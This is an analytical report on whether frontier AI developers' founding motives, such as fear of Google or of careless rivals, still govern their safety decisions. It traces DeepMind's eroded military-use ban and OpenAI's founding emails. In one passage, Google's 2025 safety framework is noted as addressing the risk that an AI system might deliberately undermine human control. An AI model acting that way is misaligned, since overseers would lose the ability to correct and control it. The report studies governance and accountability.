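# Whether AI Developers' Founding Motives Shape How They Handle Safety

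## What does the question ask, and what would count as an answer?

Several of the few companies that build the most capable AI models were founded out of worry about one of the others. Sam Altman and Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 largely to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before Google and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021 because they were alarmed that Altman "was moving too quickly and too carelessly", according to an opinion piece in The Spectator Australia. Musk, by then estranged from OpenAI, started xAI in 2023.

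Each of these founders added a competitor to the field to protect against a dangerous one. OpenAI was founded to counter Google, as Windows Central reports in *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, and within eight years former OpenAI staff and an OpenAI co-founder had set up companies to counter OpenAI. Nielsen's *How AI Labs Proliferate* presents the pattern as a joke in which a fifteenth lab appears soon after fourteen labs agree that nobody else is fit to build superintelligence.

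The question is whether the fears that led to the founding of these companies still affect how they handle safety: how long they test a model, when they release it, who can overrule the chief executive, and how fast they develop AI.

### The labs and who controls them

Five frontier developers matter most here. A frontier developer, or "lab", is a company or laboratory that trains some of the most capable AI models, or aims to, as the youngest of the five does.

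- DeepMind (2010): Hassabis's laboratory, which Google now owns.
- OpenAI (2015): a nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group.
- Anthropic (2021): a public benefit corporation, on the stock market since November 2026.
- xAI (2023): part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026.
- Safe Superintelligence (2024): a private company under Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

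Voting control of a company does not always match share ownership. The OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's 27 percent, but it appoints every member of the company's board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. SpaceX went public in June 2026, and Musk holds 80 percent of its votes according to Landymore (2026), in *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX*. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake elects three of the seven directors. The founders have a 50.1 percent majority among the shareholders who elect another three, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

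### Terms

A founding motive is the reason founders gave, in public or in private, for starting an AI developer. The definition relies on stated reasons because nobody can inspect the reasons people actually held. One founding motive, the counterweight motive, is to prevent a named rival from controlling advanced AI alone.

A safety decision is a choice that trades speed, money or capability against the risk of harm, such as how long to test a model or whether to release it. A mission commitment is a promise about a lab's purpose or conduct, made in its charter, corporate form or policies, that outsiders can compare with what the lab did.

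OpenAI and Anthropic have each made a mission commitment part of their legal form, the public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, a stated public purpose, and, under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives Anthropic's stated purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run.

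The public benefit corporation form binds directors less than its name suggests. Under the Delaware statute, directors owe no duty to the members of the public who stand to benefit, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing rule. Those who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million of its stock if that is less. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion in October 2025, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion and a 2 percent stake about $10 billion. At a listed company of Anthropic's size, shareholders need only $2 million of stock to sue.

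A shareholder who gets to court then faces a strong protection for directors. Courts treat a decision as proper if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. A Delaware court applied this rule in July 2026 to MPower, a student lender whose directors had accepted rescue finance that let two lenders convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the court dismissed the shareholders' claim and held that directors of a public benefit corporation, unlike those of an ordinary company, need not seek the best price when control changes hands. Little in the law requires such a board to give up money for its mission, but the board is allowed to, so it cannot claim that the law forced it to choose profit over caution.

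### Three fears that accounts often run together

Some founders feared the technology itself, whoever built it. Some feared that one company, person or government would control it. Others thought a particular rival was careless. In early 2023, Altman expressed the first two fears in one sentence, saying that a misaligned AGI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) could do grievous harm, and so could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

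The fears call for different remedies. Someone who fears only the technology has reason to slow everyone down, but has reason to start a lab only if they also believe others will build it anyway. This fear also does little to distinguish the labs, because the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed public warnings about AI in 2023, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site.

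A second strong lab helps guard against concentrated control, even if it is no more careful than the first. Fortune, writing about Musk's xAI, quotes a warning against "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI". Founding a lab as a counterweight addresses this concern and is compatible with moving fast, since a lab can stop Google from controlling AGI alone only by keeping up with it. But founders who oppose concentrated control on principle should also limit their own power. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had sought a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. If Altman's testimony is accurate, Musk objected more to Hassabis having control than to any one person having it.

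Founders who leave a rival because they fear it is careless imply that their own lab will test longer and release more slowly. This fear gives the clearest standard of the three for judging later conduct, and it is the one commentators usually attribute to Anthropic's founders.

### Three candidate answers

One answer is that founding motives last. Founders hire the first staff, write the charter and often keep the votes, so their motives can persist after the conditions that produced them have gone. OpenAI says its mission "continues to guide everything we do". Anthropic's voting arrangements at least make it possible for its founders' motives to last. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay.

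Another possibility is that competition overrides the founding motives, however sincere they were. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement in mid-2026 making a similar point, that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but any one that cooperates alone loses.

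Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, read OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 similarly. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft and the employees objected, and within five days Altman had returned and the board was out. They write that "commercial interests prevailed". The episode fits this answer only loosely, because the pressure came from an investor and staff, not a rival lab.

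Another possibility is that founding motives were never the main cause of labs' conduct. Labs may act on what customers pay for, what governments demand or what founders want for themselves, and the founding story may just be part of their image. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) calls Anthropic's safety-first stance both its "strongest differentiator" and its "biggest constraint". Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics call the company's warnings "doom marketing". Altman likewise explained Musk's conduct by self-interest when he testified that Musk wanted profit and control.

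The answers differ in what they predict:

| Answer | While a commitment is cheap | When it becomes costly | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motives last | The lab keeps it | The lab still keeps it and bears the loss; labs with different motives act differently | Labs with different motives make the same choices under pressure |
| Competition overrides motives | The lab keeps it, and takes more care than labs without the motive | The lab weakens it, often soon after a rival's advance; labs grow alike | A lab bears a large loss while its rivals press ahead |
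| Motives were never the main cause | The lab keeps it if that helps with customers, recruits or officials | The lab keeps it only if somebody rewards it for doing so | Labs in the same market position act differently, in line with their founding motives |

The two sceptical answers are easy to confuse because, under both, a lab drops a promise that does it more harm than good. Early conduct could help distinguish them. If competition weakened a real motive, labs founded out of concern for safety should have been more careful than others before the pressure rose, and should become more careful again if it eased, for instance because a law bound every lab at once.

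### Why a costly decision is better evidence

A lab could talk a great deal about safety under any of the three answers. Publishing a charter warning about AI's dangers costs almost nothing, so a sincere lab would do it, and so would a lab that only wanted recruits, customers or friendly regulators. Holding back a finished model while a rival sells one costs a lot, so a lab that doesn't value its commitment to safety will rarely do it.

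Evidence about a lab's motive can vary widely in strength, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a lab's founding motive still governs its conduct. If 95 percent of labs still governed by their founding motive would issue a safety statement, and 90 percent of other labs would too, a statement should raise the observer's estimate only to 51 percent. Now suppose that 40 percent of the labs still governed by their motive would hold back a profitable model, compared with 5 percent of the others. Seeing a lab hold one back should raise the estimate from 50 percent to 89. Seeing a lab release the model should change the estimate less, lowering it from 50 percent to 39, because many labs still governed by their motive would release it too.

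By this standard, much of what lab leaders say is weak evidence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September 2026 that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd". OpenAI gives up nothing by saying this until it slows down. Anthropic also gave up little when it suggested in June 2026 that the world might benefit from a slowdown, because it made the suggestion on the condition that its peers agree.

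Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of a public benefit corporation comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposes checking whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. OpenAI's Foundation has a comparable formal power to halt a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that still considers the company's 2025 restructuring contrary to its charitable mission. Such a power is evidence about motives only once someone uses it, or fails to use it when they clearly should have.

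A good test case involves a promise that the lab made before the decision and that was specific enough to tell whether the lab broke it. The lab must also have lost money, time, capability or control by keeping the promise, without a separate reward that made up for the loss. The last condition is the hardest to meet. In early 2026 Anthropic put a very large Pentagon contract at risk in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Losing it would be a real cost, but the same stance may attract business customers who like restraint, and only the net loss counts as evidence of motive.

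A founding motive can still govern a lab without making it careful. A lab founded as a counterweight, to keep Google from controlling AGI alone, might cut short a safety test to keep pace with Google, and that would be consistent with its founders' motive. Altman made a similar argument in his defence in court, that only a for-profit structure could raise the money that safe and powerful AI would need.

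### Limits of the evidence

Five labs are too few for statistical analysis, and they are not independent cases. Musk was involved in two of them. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) recounts that Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, led the move to dismiss Altman in 2023, and then founded Safe Superintelligence with a promise to release no intermediate products. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI. Shared people may therefore explain similarities between the labs as well as shared pressure does, and personal quarrels may explain some of the differences.

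Safe Superintelligence also provides less evidence than its founding story might suggest, because it has had no release to delay. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company had no product in July 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product could be close.

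Much of the evidence about founders' motives comes from people who stand to gain if their account is believed. The OpenAI founders' emails became public through Musk's lawsuit, and each side quoted the parts that helped its case. Musk presented himself in court as the defender of the original safety mission, while Altman described him as wanting ownership. The May 2026 verdict does not settle which account is right because, as Murray and Andhov stress, the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late.

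Companies also select what they disclose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". Anthropic wrote it for prospective investors, so it may understate the company's readiness to make sacrifices for safety, much as a founding charter may overstate it.

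Nobody can observe how an AI developer would have handled safety with different founding motives or different competitors. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* tracks one of Anthropic's binding safety commitments against the company's valuation. The commitment existed at $4 billion, was still in place at $183 billion in September 2025, and was gone at $380 billion. The article rightly stops short of saying that the valuation caused the change. The dates would fit if competition overrode the founding motive, if the motive never mattered much, or if a sincere lab had come to think the promise no longer made anyone safer. Published company safety scores permit some comparison with labs that have no such founding story, but they can't show how Google would have acted without competition from OpenAI.

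The public record probably also overrepresents broken promises, because outsiders notice when a company deletes a public commitment but seldom learn that a lab held back a model for another month of testing.

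## Why was DeepMind founded, and did its conditions survive inside Google?

DeepMind came first, so its founders had no rival lab to counter. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, started it in London in 2010 with Shane Legg, an AI researcher, and Mustafa Suleyman, who had worked in charities and public policy. Crosley's *Engineering Philosophy* describes their pitch as a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else.

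Legg was open about the dangers of the technology he was helping to build. In a 2011 interview, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. That December, he repeated a forecast for human-level AI in which the most likely year was 2025 and the average of his estimates was 2028.

According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, he hoped that a single team would do the work in a scientific effort modeled on the Manhattan Project. In a 2022 episode of DeepMind's podcast, he described how it might end. As systems neared a dangerous level, their builders would stop making them more powerful, and the world's best mathematicians would study them until they understood the limits.

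A team can stop like this only if nobody is close behind. With a two-year lead, it can spend a year on checks and still finish first, but with a two-month lead, a competitor could pass it during that year. The plan also required everyone else to trust whoever ran the project. Musk did not trust Hassabis or Google's co-founder Larry Page to run it, and the LessWrong review, quoting Mallaby, describes how the founding of OpenAI ended hopes for a single team.

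Legg's fears are better evidence than Hassabis's recollections because Legg stated them in 2011, before DeepMind had a parent company or a record to defend. Mallaby's book, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. The book therefore depends heavily on Hassabis's own later account of his early intentions, and it reflects well on him to remember wanting a careful project under his leadership.

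### The sale and the ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, after Facebook had also tried to buy it. Because both companies were interested, the founders could ask for more than money, and they reportedly obtained two conditions.

One of DeepMind's conditions was an ethics board. Within two weeks of the deal, Lin and Selinger (2014) wrote in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* that DeepMind had insisted on the board, and asked what the company was so worried about. They also noted that Google had bought seven robotics companies the previous December, including Boston Dynamics, which had US military contracts.

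The other condition, by Hassabis's account, was a term in the sale agreement that barred armed forces and intelligence services from any use of DeepMind's technology. Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist, quotes him in the essay *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders can't check the wording, how long the term was meant to last, or whether Google was free to end it.

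DeepMind declined to say who sat on the ethics board. In a 2016 MIT Technology Review profile, excerpted in *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (pbokelly, 2016), Hassabis said the members' names would probably come out "shortly". He added that the board had little to do yet, because DeepMind was "nowhere near anything we would be worried about", and that its purpose for now was to bring members up to speed.

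Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk describes a safety council, which appears to be the same board, that met once, at Musk's company SpaceX. Hassabis, Page, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman attended, and Musk's chief of staff recalled that Musk left thinking the council was worthless. Musk opposed Google's plans by then, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. Still, no public record shows the board reviewing, delaying or stopping anything.

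DeepMind set up an ethics unit in 2017 (AFP, *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence*, 2017). In its founding post, the unit promised that AI would remain under "meaningful human control" and called for scientific inquiry into what this would take. The unit researched ethics, which is different from deciding whether a project goes ahead.

### The attempt at independence

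DeepMind's managers spent years seeking a legal structure that Google could not simply override. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Singh's (2021) *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* notes that the Journal relied on people familiar with the matter. The Journal also reported that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

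The founders had wanted a check on Google, but Google executives now held most of the seats on the oversight body. Google had an ordinary commercial reason to refuse DeepMind independence, because it was paying for the research and an independent DeepMind could have withheld the results.

In remarks to Mallaby that Turner quotes, Hassabis said he had first wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning that it would hold no matter who ran the parent company or what they wanted. He then decided to build trust with Google's leaders and keep a seat "at the table", so that he could help to decide when a safety issue came up. He was explaining a negotiation he had lost, and may have made a retreat sound more like a choice than it was. Even so, readers can judge the approach he describes by whether his presence changed a decision that mattered.

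### The military condition as a test

The ban on military use is the founding condition outsiders can follow most easily. It was specific, it came before the decisions it was meant to govern, and keeping it later meant giving up more. In 2014 Google gave up little by accepting it, because DeepMind had almost nothing an army could use. Over the next twelve years, the limits steadily loosened.

| Year | Limit on military use | Where it stood | Kind of evidence |
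|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | No military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology | Sale agreement | Hassabis's account |
| 2018 | No AI in weapons meant mainly to injure people, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Google's AI principles | Published text |
| 2025 | No ban by category; the benefits must substantially outweigh the risks | Google's revised principles | Published text |
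| 2026 | Any lawful purpose, on classified networks | Contract with the Pentagon | Press reports |

The 2018 principles came out of a staff protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the contract, and Google did not renew it, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*. The principles covered all of Google, so they reached further than the promise made to DeepMind, but they were weaker because they allowed military work other than weapons and some surveillance. That year, DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean (later Google's chief scientist) publicly pledged never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

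Google dropped the weapons and surveillance bans on 4 February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. The post, *Responsible AI*, never mentions the bans. It gives several reasons for revising the principles: AI had become a general-purpose technology, governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and there was a "global competition taking place for AI leadership". It argues that democracies should lead and that companies sharing their values should help support national security.

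This argument applies the counterweight motive to countries, with the United States and its allies in the role of the careful lab. It could justify supplying a democratic government's armed forces. It is a much weaker justification for dropping a ban on surveillance that violates international norms, since respect for those norms is part of what is supposed to make democracies the better leaders. In the post, Google promises to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", which may exclude some of the uses the ban covered. But Google now weighs each case itself instead of ruling out certain uses in advance.

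Hassabis said in an interview after the change that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replies that Hassabis had announced the changes himself and that the two statements cannot both be true. Google's next annual report on responsible AI attributed the update only to the company's "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" (Google, 2026).

The same February 2025 post announced a stricter version of Google's safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities Google tests for and the safeguards they trigger. The new version recommended stronger security against model theft and, for the first time, addressed the risk that an AI system might deliberately undermine human control, which was close to what Legg had feared in 2011. Google gave up a limit on what customers could do with its AI while adding precautions against the AI itself, so whether it kept the military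 condition is a poor guide to how carefully it tests its models.

### The Pentagon contract and the staff

In January 2026 Hassabis told employees that Google was "leaning more" into defence and security work and that he was "very comfortable" with this, according to Claw Times, which cited a Business Insider report on a recording of the meeting. In late April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The Pentagon announced agreements with six other AI companies at the same time (AFP, 2026, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*).

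Critics object that the word "lawful" excludes little. Turner's longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, points out that US surveillance law predates modern AI, so using AI to analyse whole populations can be legal, and that the law does not forbid autonomous weapons either. More than 600 employees signed a letter arguing that Google loses its only reliable means of preventing misuse on classified work, because it cannot see what the customer does. Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, answered in a memo. According to Value The Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, he agreed that current AI is unfit for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but named no safeguard in the contract that would prevent either.

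Turner's account is the most detailed evidence of how much influence Hassabis's position gave him. Turner wrote a 25-page counter-proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never replied to Turner. About 250 staff in DeepMind and Google's research division also signed a petition. Turner addressed it to Dean because he thought Google would not miss a hundred ordinary engineers but could not easily replace Dean. Google signed the agreement anyway, and Turner left in June.

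Turner concludes that the deal contained no binding concession to employees with ethical concerns, and that its terms were "near the floor" of what he had imagined possible. He is a campaigner describing his own defeat, and he did not know what Hassabis said in private. He acknowledges that Hassabis may have averted something worse, but there is no evidence of this in what is known of the contract.

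Other employees resigned too. In June a Google director left over the contracts, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on power grids, quit in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She told colleagues she no longer expected their technology to do more good than harm (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Dean left in August to start a company, with Google as an investor. Turner credits him with honouring his pledge but acknowledges that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon.

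In London the protest turned into a union drive. The Next Web reported that UK staff had voted 98 per cent in favour of unionising, but DeepMind said in May that there had been "no vote to unionise", according to Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*. Both can be right if the union ran its own poll, since no official ballot had taken place. On 12 November two unions asked the state arbitration committee to trigger an official ballot covering roughly 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to both sides. By 1 December Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, expected a vote soon and put the number of staff at 1,200.

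The organisers want an end to military use, the return of the weapons pledge, an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Apart from the right of refusal, these demands are close to what the founders asked of Google in 2014.

### Google's interests, or ChatGPT?

One interpretation is that Google's interests as the parent company overrode the founders' conditions. The timing supports this for the conditions on governance. Google ended the independence talks in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when no rival's product was threatening its business. By then, the ethics board had existed for years without visible effect.

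On another reading, Google's money and market position protected DeepMind's caution until ChatGPT ended that protection. Search advertising paid for years of work on the board game Go and on protein structures, so DeepMind did not have to sell a chatbot to survive. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to speed up its response to OpenAI. Hassabis reacted to ChatGPT by saying "This is war", according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), and he moved researchers from their own projects onto shared code with defined goals.

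The second reading explains the change of pace better than the first. It is less clear how much credit DeepMind deserves for the quiet years. Caution was easy while nobody else was close, and Hassabis said in 2016 that there was nothing yet to worry about. A lab that cared little about safety might also have spent those years on Go.

The merger also made the military condition far more expensive to keep. In 2014 the promise covered a small research company's work. After 2023 DeepMind's technology included Gemini, the model behind much of what Google sells, so honouring the original term would have meant withholding Google's main AI product from every army and intelligence service. Google was also competing with Amazon and Microsoft for defence cloud contracts. This commercial pressure fits the idea that competition overrides founding motives, but Google still had a choice. Anthropic, which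 had a smaller business to fall back on, refused the Pentagon's terms in the same months, and the government retaliated by labelling it a supply-chain risk.

Legal independence might not have saved the conditions either. OpenAI's nonprofit board had formal control when it dismissed Altman, but it still had to reinstate him. An independent DeepMind would have needed an investor to pay for its computers, and that investor could have pressed for much the same things as Google did.

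In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, saying he wanted time for "the big picture". His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). A few weeks before the move, Hassabis had proposed, in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a standards body within the US government to oversee every company that builds a frontier model. Such a body would be closer to the "trustless" safety he had first wanted, because its authority would not depend on his standing with Google.

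## What did OpenAI's founders fear about Google?

In April 2026 Elon Musk told a jury that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over future digital life. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's account of a 2015 meeting in which Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, and used the word after Musk raised the risks. *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that Musk also testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent in AI, and that "there was no counterbalance".

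Page's remark can explain only why Musk took part. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, proposed the lab to Musk in an email that gave his own reason for it. That email and many others became public after Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, lists them by date, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the trial exhibits.

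### A lab to get there before Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn start-up-like rewards if it worked. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation".

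Even if nobody can stop AI, a second lab may bring it sooner or make the first lab hurry. Altman considered neither possibility in the email, and he didn't explain what was wrong with Google. Hassabis had also hoped for a Manhattan Project, so the two plans differed more in who would be in charge than in method. Altman was writing to a possible donor who already feared AI, and may have chosen the argument most likely to appeal to him.

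Altman sent Musk details of the plan on 24 June. The lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people held the technology seemed the safest. Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern the lab: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. When it was not obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, the five would decide. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

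The plan was less distributed than it sounded, since five people would have had the final say over a technology that Altman expected to change the world. Altman also wanted his lab to be first, though a close second could have been enough to balance Google. He had promised in May to support all regulation "aggressively", but he now advised holding back a planned letter about it until the lab was under way.

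That October Altman proposed a check on the lab itself, a Safety Board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, with himself and Musk as its first two members. By 20 November he had given that role to the nonprofit's board of directors. The bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would mention the rule.

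This resembled the ethics board that DeepMind's founders had sought from Google in 2014, and it had a similar weakness. The people running the lab would also have judged whether its work was safe to release, because the directors were to be Altman, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board would elect. Still, Altman proposed the rule in private, before the lab had anything to release, so it is better evidence of concern than a public statement would be. Musk's reply dealt with the corporate structure and did not mention the rule.

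### Openness as a principle and a recruiting pitch

Musk wanted to name the lab Freemind, to contrast it with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In early December he and Altman exchanged drafts of the launch announcement, both of which promised to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible". Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

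On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined OpenAI, and he asked Musk whether he could raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000. He said the recruits felt great and were saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The moral case against Google was therefore useful to OpenAI from its first day, whether or not the founders believed it.

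Three weeks later, Hassabis warned Musk that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. His name was blacked out when the message was first published, but the trial exhibit identifies him as the sender. He linked to an essay about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves so fast that nobody has time to respond. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, a lab that publishes everything could help a reckless group with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind.

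Hassabis had an interest in discrediting a competitor's main selling point, but Sutskever accepted much of the argument within an hour of receiving it. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because the "open" in its name meant sharing the benefits of AI with everyone, not sharing the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the message.

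The exchange shows that the founders took the danger seriously when a rival raised it, and that their case for openness was partly about hiring. They were open about the danger. In March 2016, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed telling a Wired fact-checker that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, but his draft answer did not mention recruitment.

### What they thought Google would do

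Musk sounded more anxious about DeepMind in private in early 2016. On 19 February he guessed that its chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that if it won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to AI Directory, Brockman testified that Musk brought up Hassabis many times, seemed "fixated" on him and once asked over dinner whether Hassabis was evil.

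In these emails, the founders mainly feared that Google, and Hassabis in particular, would control AGI alone. This gave them a reason to keep up with Google rather than go slower. Musk's story about Page adds a related fear, that the people in control might not mind if machines replaced humanity. The founders hardly ever accused Google of carelessness. They did not complain that DeepMind tested too little or published too soon, and Hassabis was more cautious about publishing than they were. They came closest to such an accusation in 2018, when Brockman contrasted serious safety work with the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions.

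### The fear turns on Musk

By mid-2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations could buy, and they began to discuss a for-profit company. Their concern about who would control AGI then extended to one another. In late August Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, told him that Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable condition was an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They could accept Musk's control for two or three years. Musk called this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company. Around the same time, he agreed that his family office manager should keep withholding his usual quarterly donation of $5 million.

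On 13 September, Musk set out terms under which he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but said this would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. Altman later testified that Musk refused to commit in a contract to giving up control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

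The parties' accounts of the ownership terms also differ. Altman told the court that Musk wanted 90 percent, according to Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial* (2026). Brockman and Zilis put the figure at 50 to 60 percent in writing at the time, though Altman may have been describing an earlier demand. One ownership table, which came from Brockman and Sutskever themselves, gave Musk 51.2 percent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11 percent each. OpenAI (2024) acknowledges that they came close to accepting Musk's terms.

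Sutskever and Brockman changed their minds on 20 September. They wrote in an email to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Hassabis could create one, and they shared his fear. They argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had convinced them that absolute control was very important to him.

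They questioned Altman's motives too. They did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, since his stated reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it fitted his political goals. According to California Insider, Altman explained at the trial that he had been considering a run for governor. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from pressing the issue of control.

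Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. He did not want to be "a fool" who paid for other people's start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

If we judge motives by what people risk losing for them, this is the best evidence in the emails that the fear of concentrated power was sincere. Sutskever and Brockman applied the argument against Google to an ally and risked losing OpenAI's biggest donor, who had supplied 70 percent of its cash, according to Brockman's notes. They also wrote this years before any lawsuit, and they included criticism of themselves.

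But Brockman's private journal shows that he had both a principled and a financial reason for refusing Musk. He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics", and asked himself, "Financially, what would take me to $1B?", in passages reproduced by 3DTested. He testified that the mission had always been his first goal (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*).

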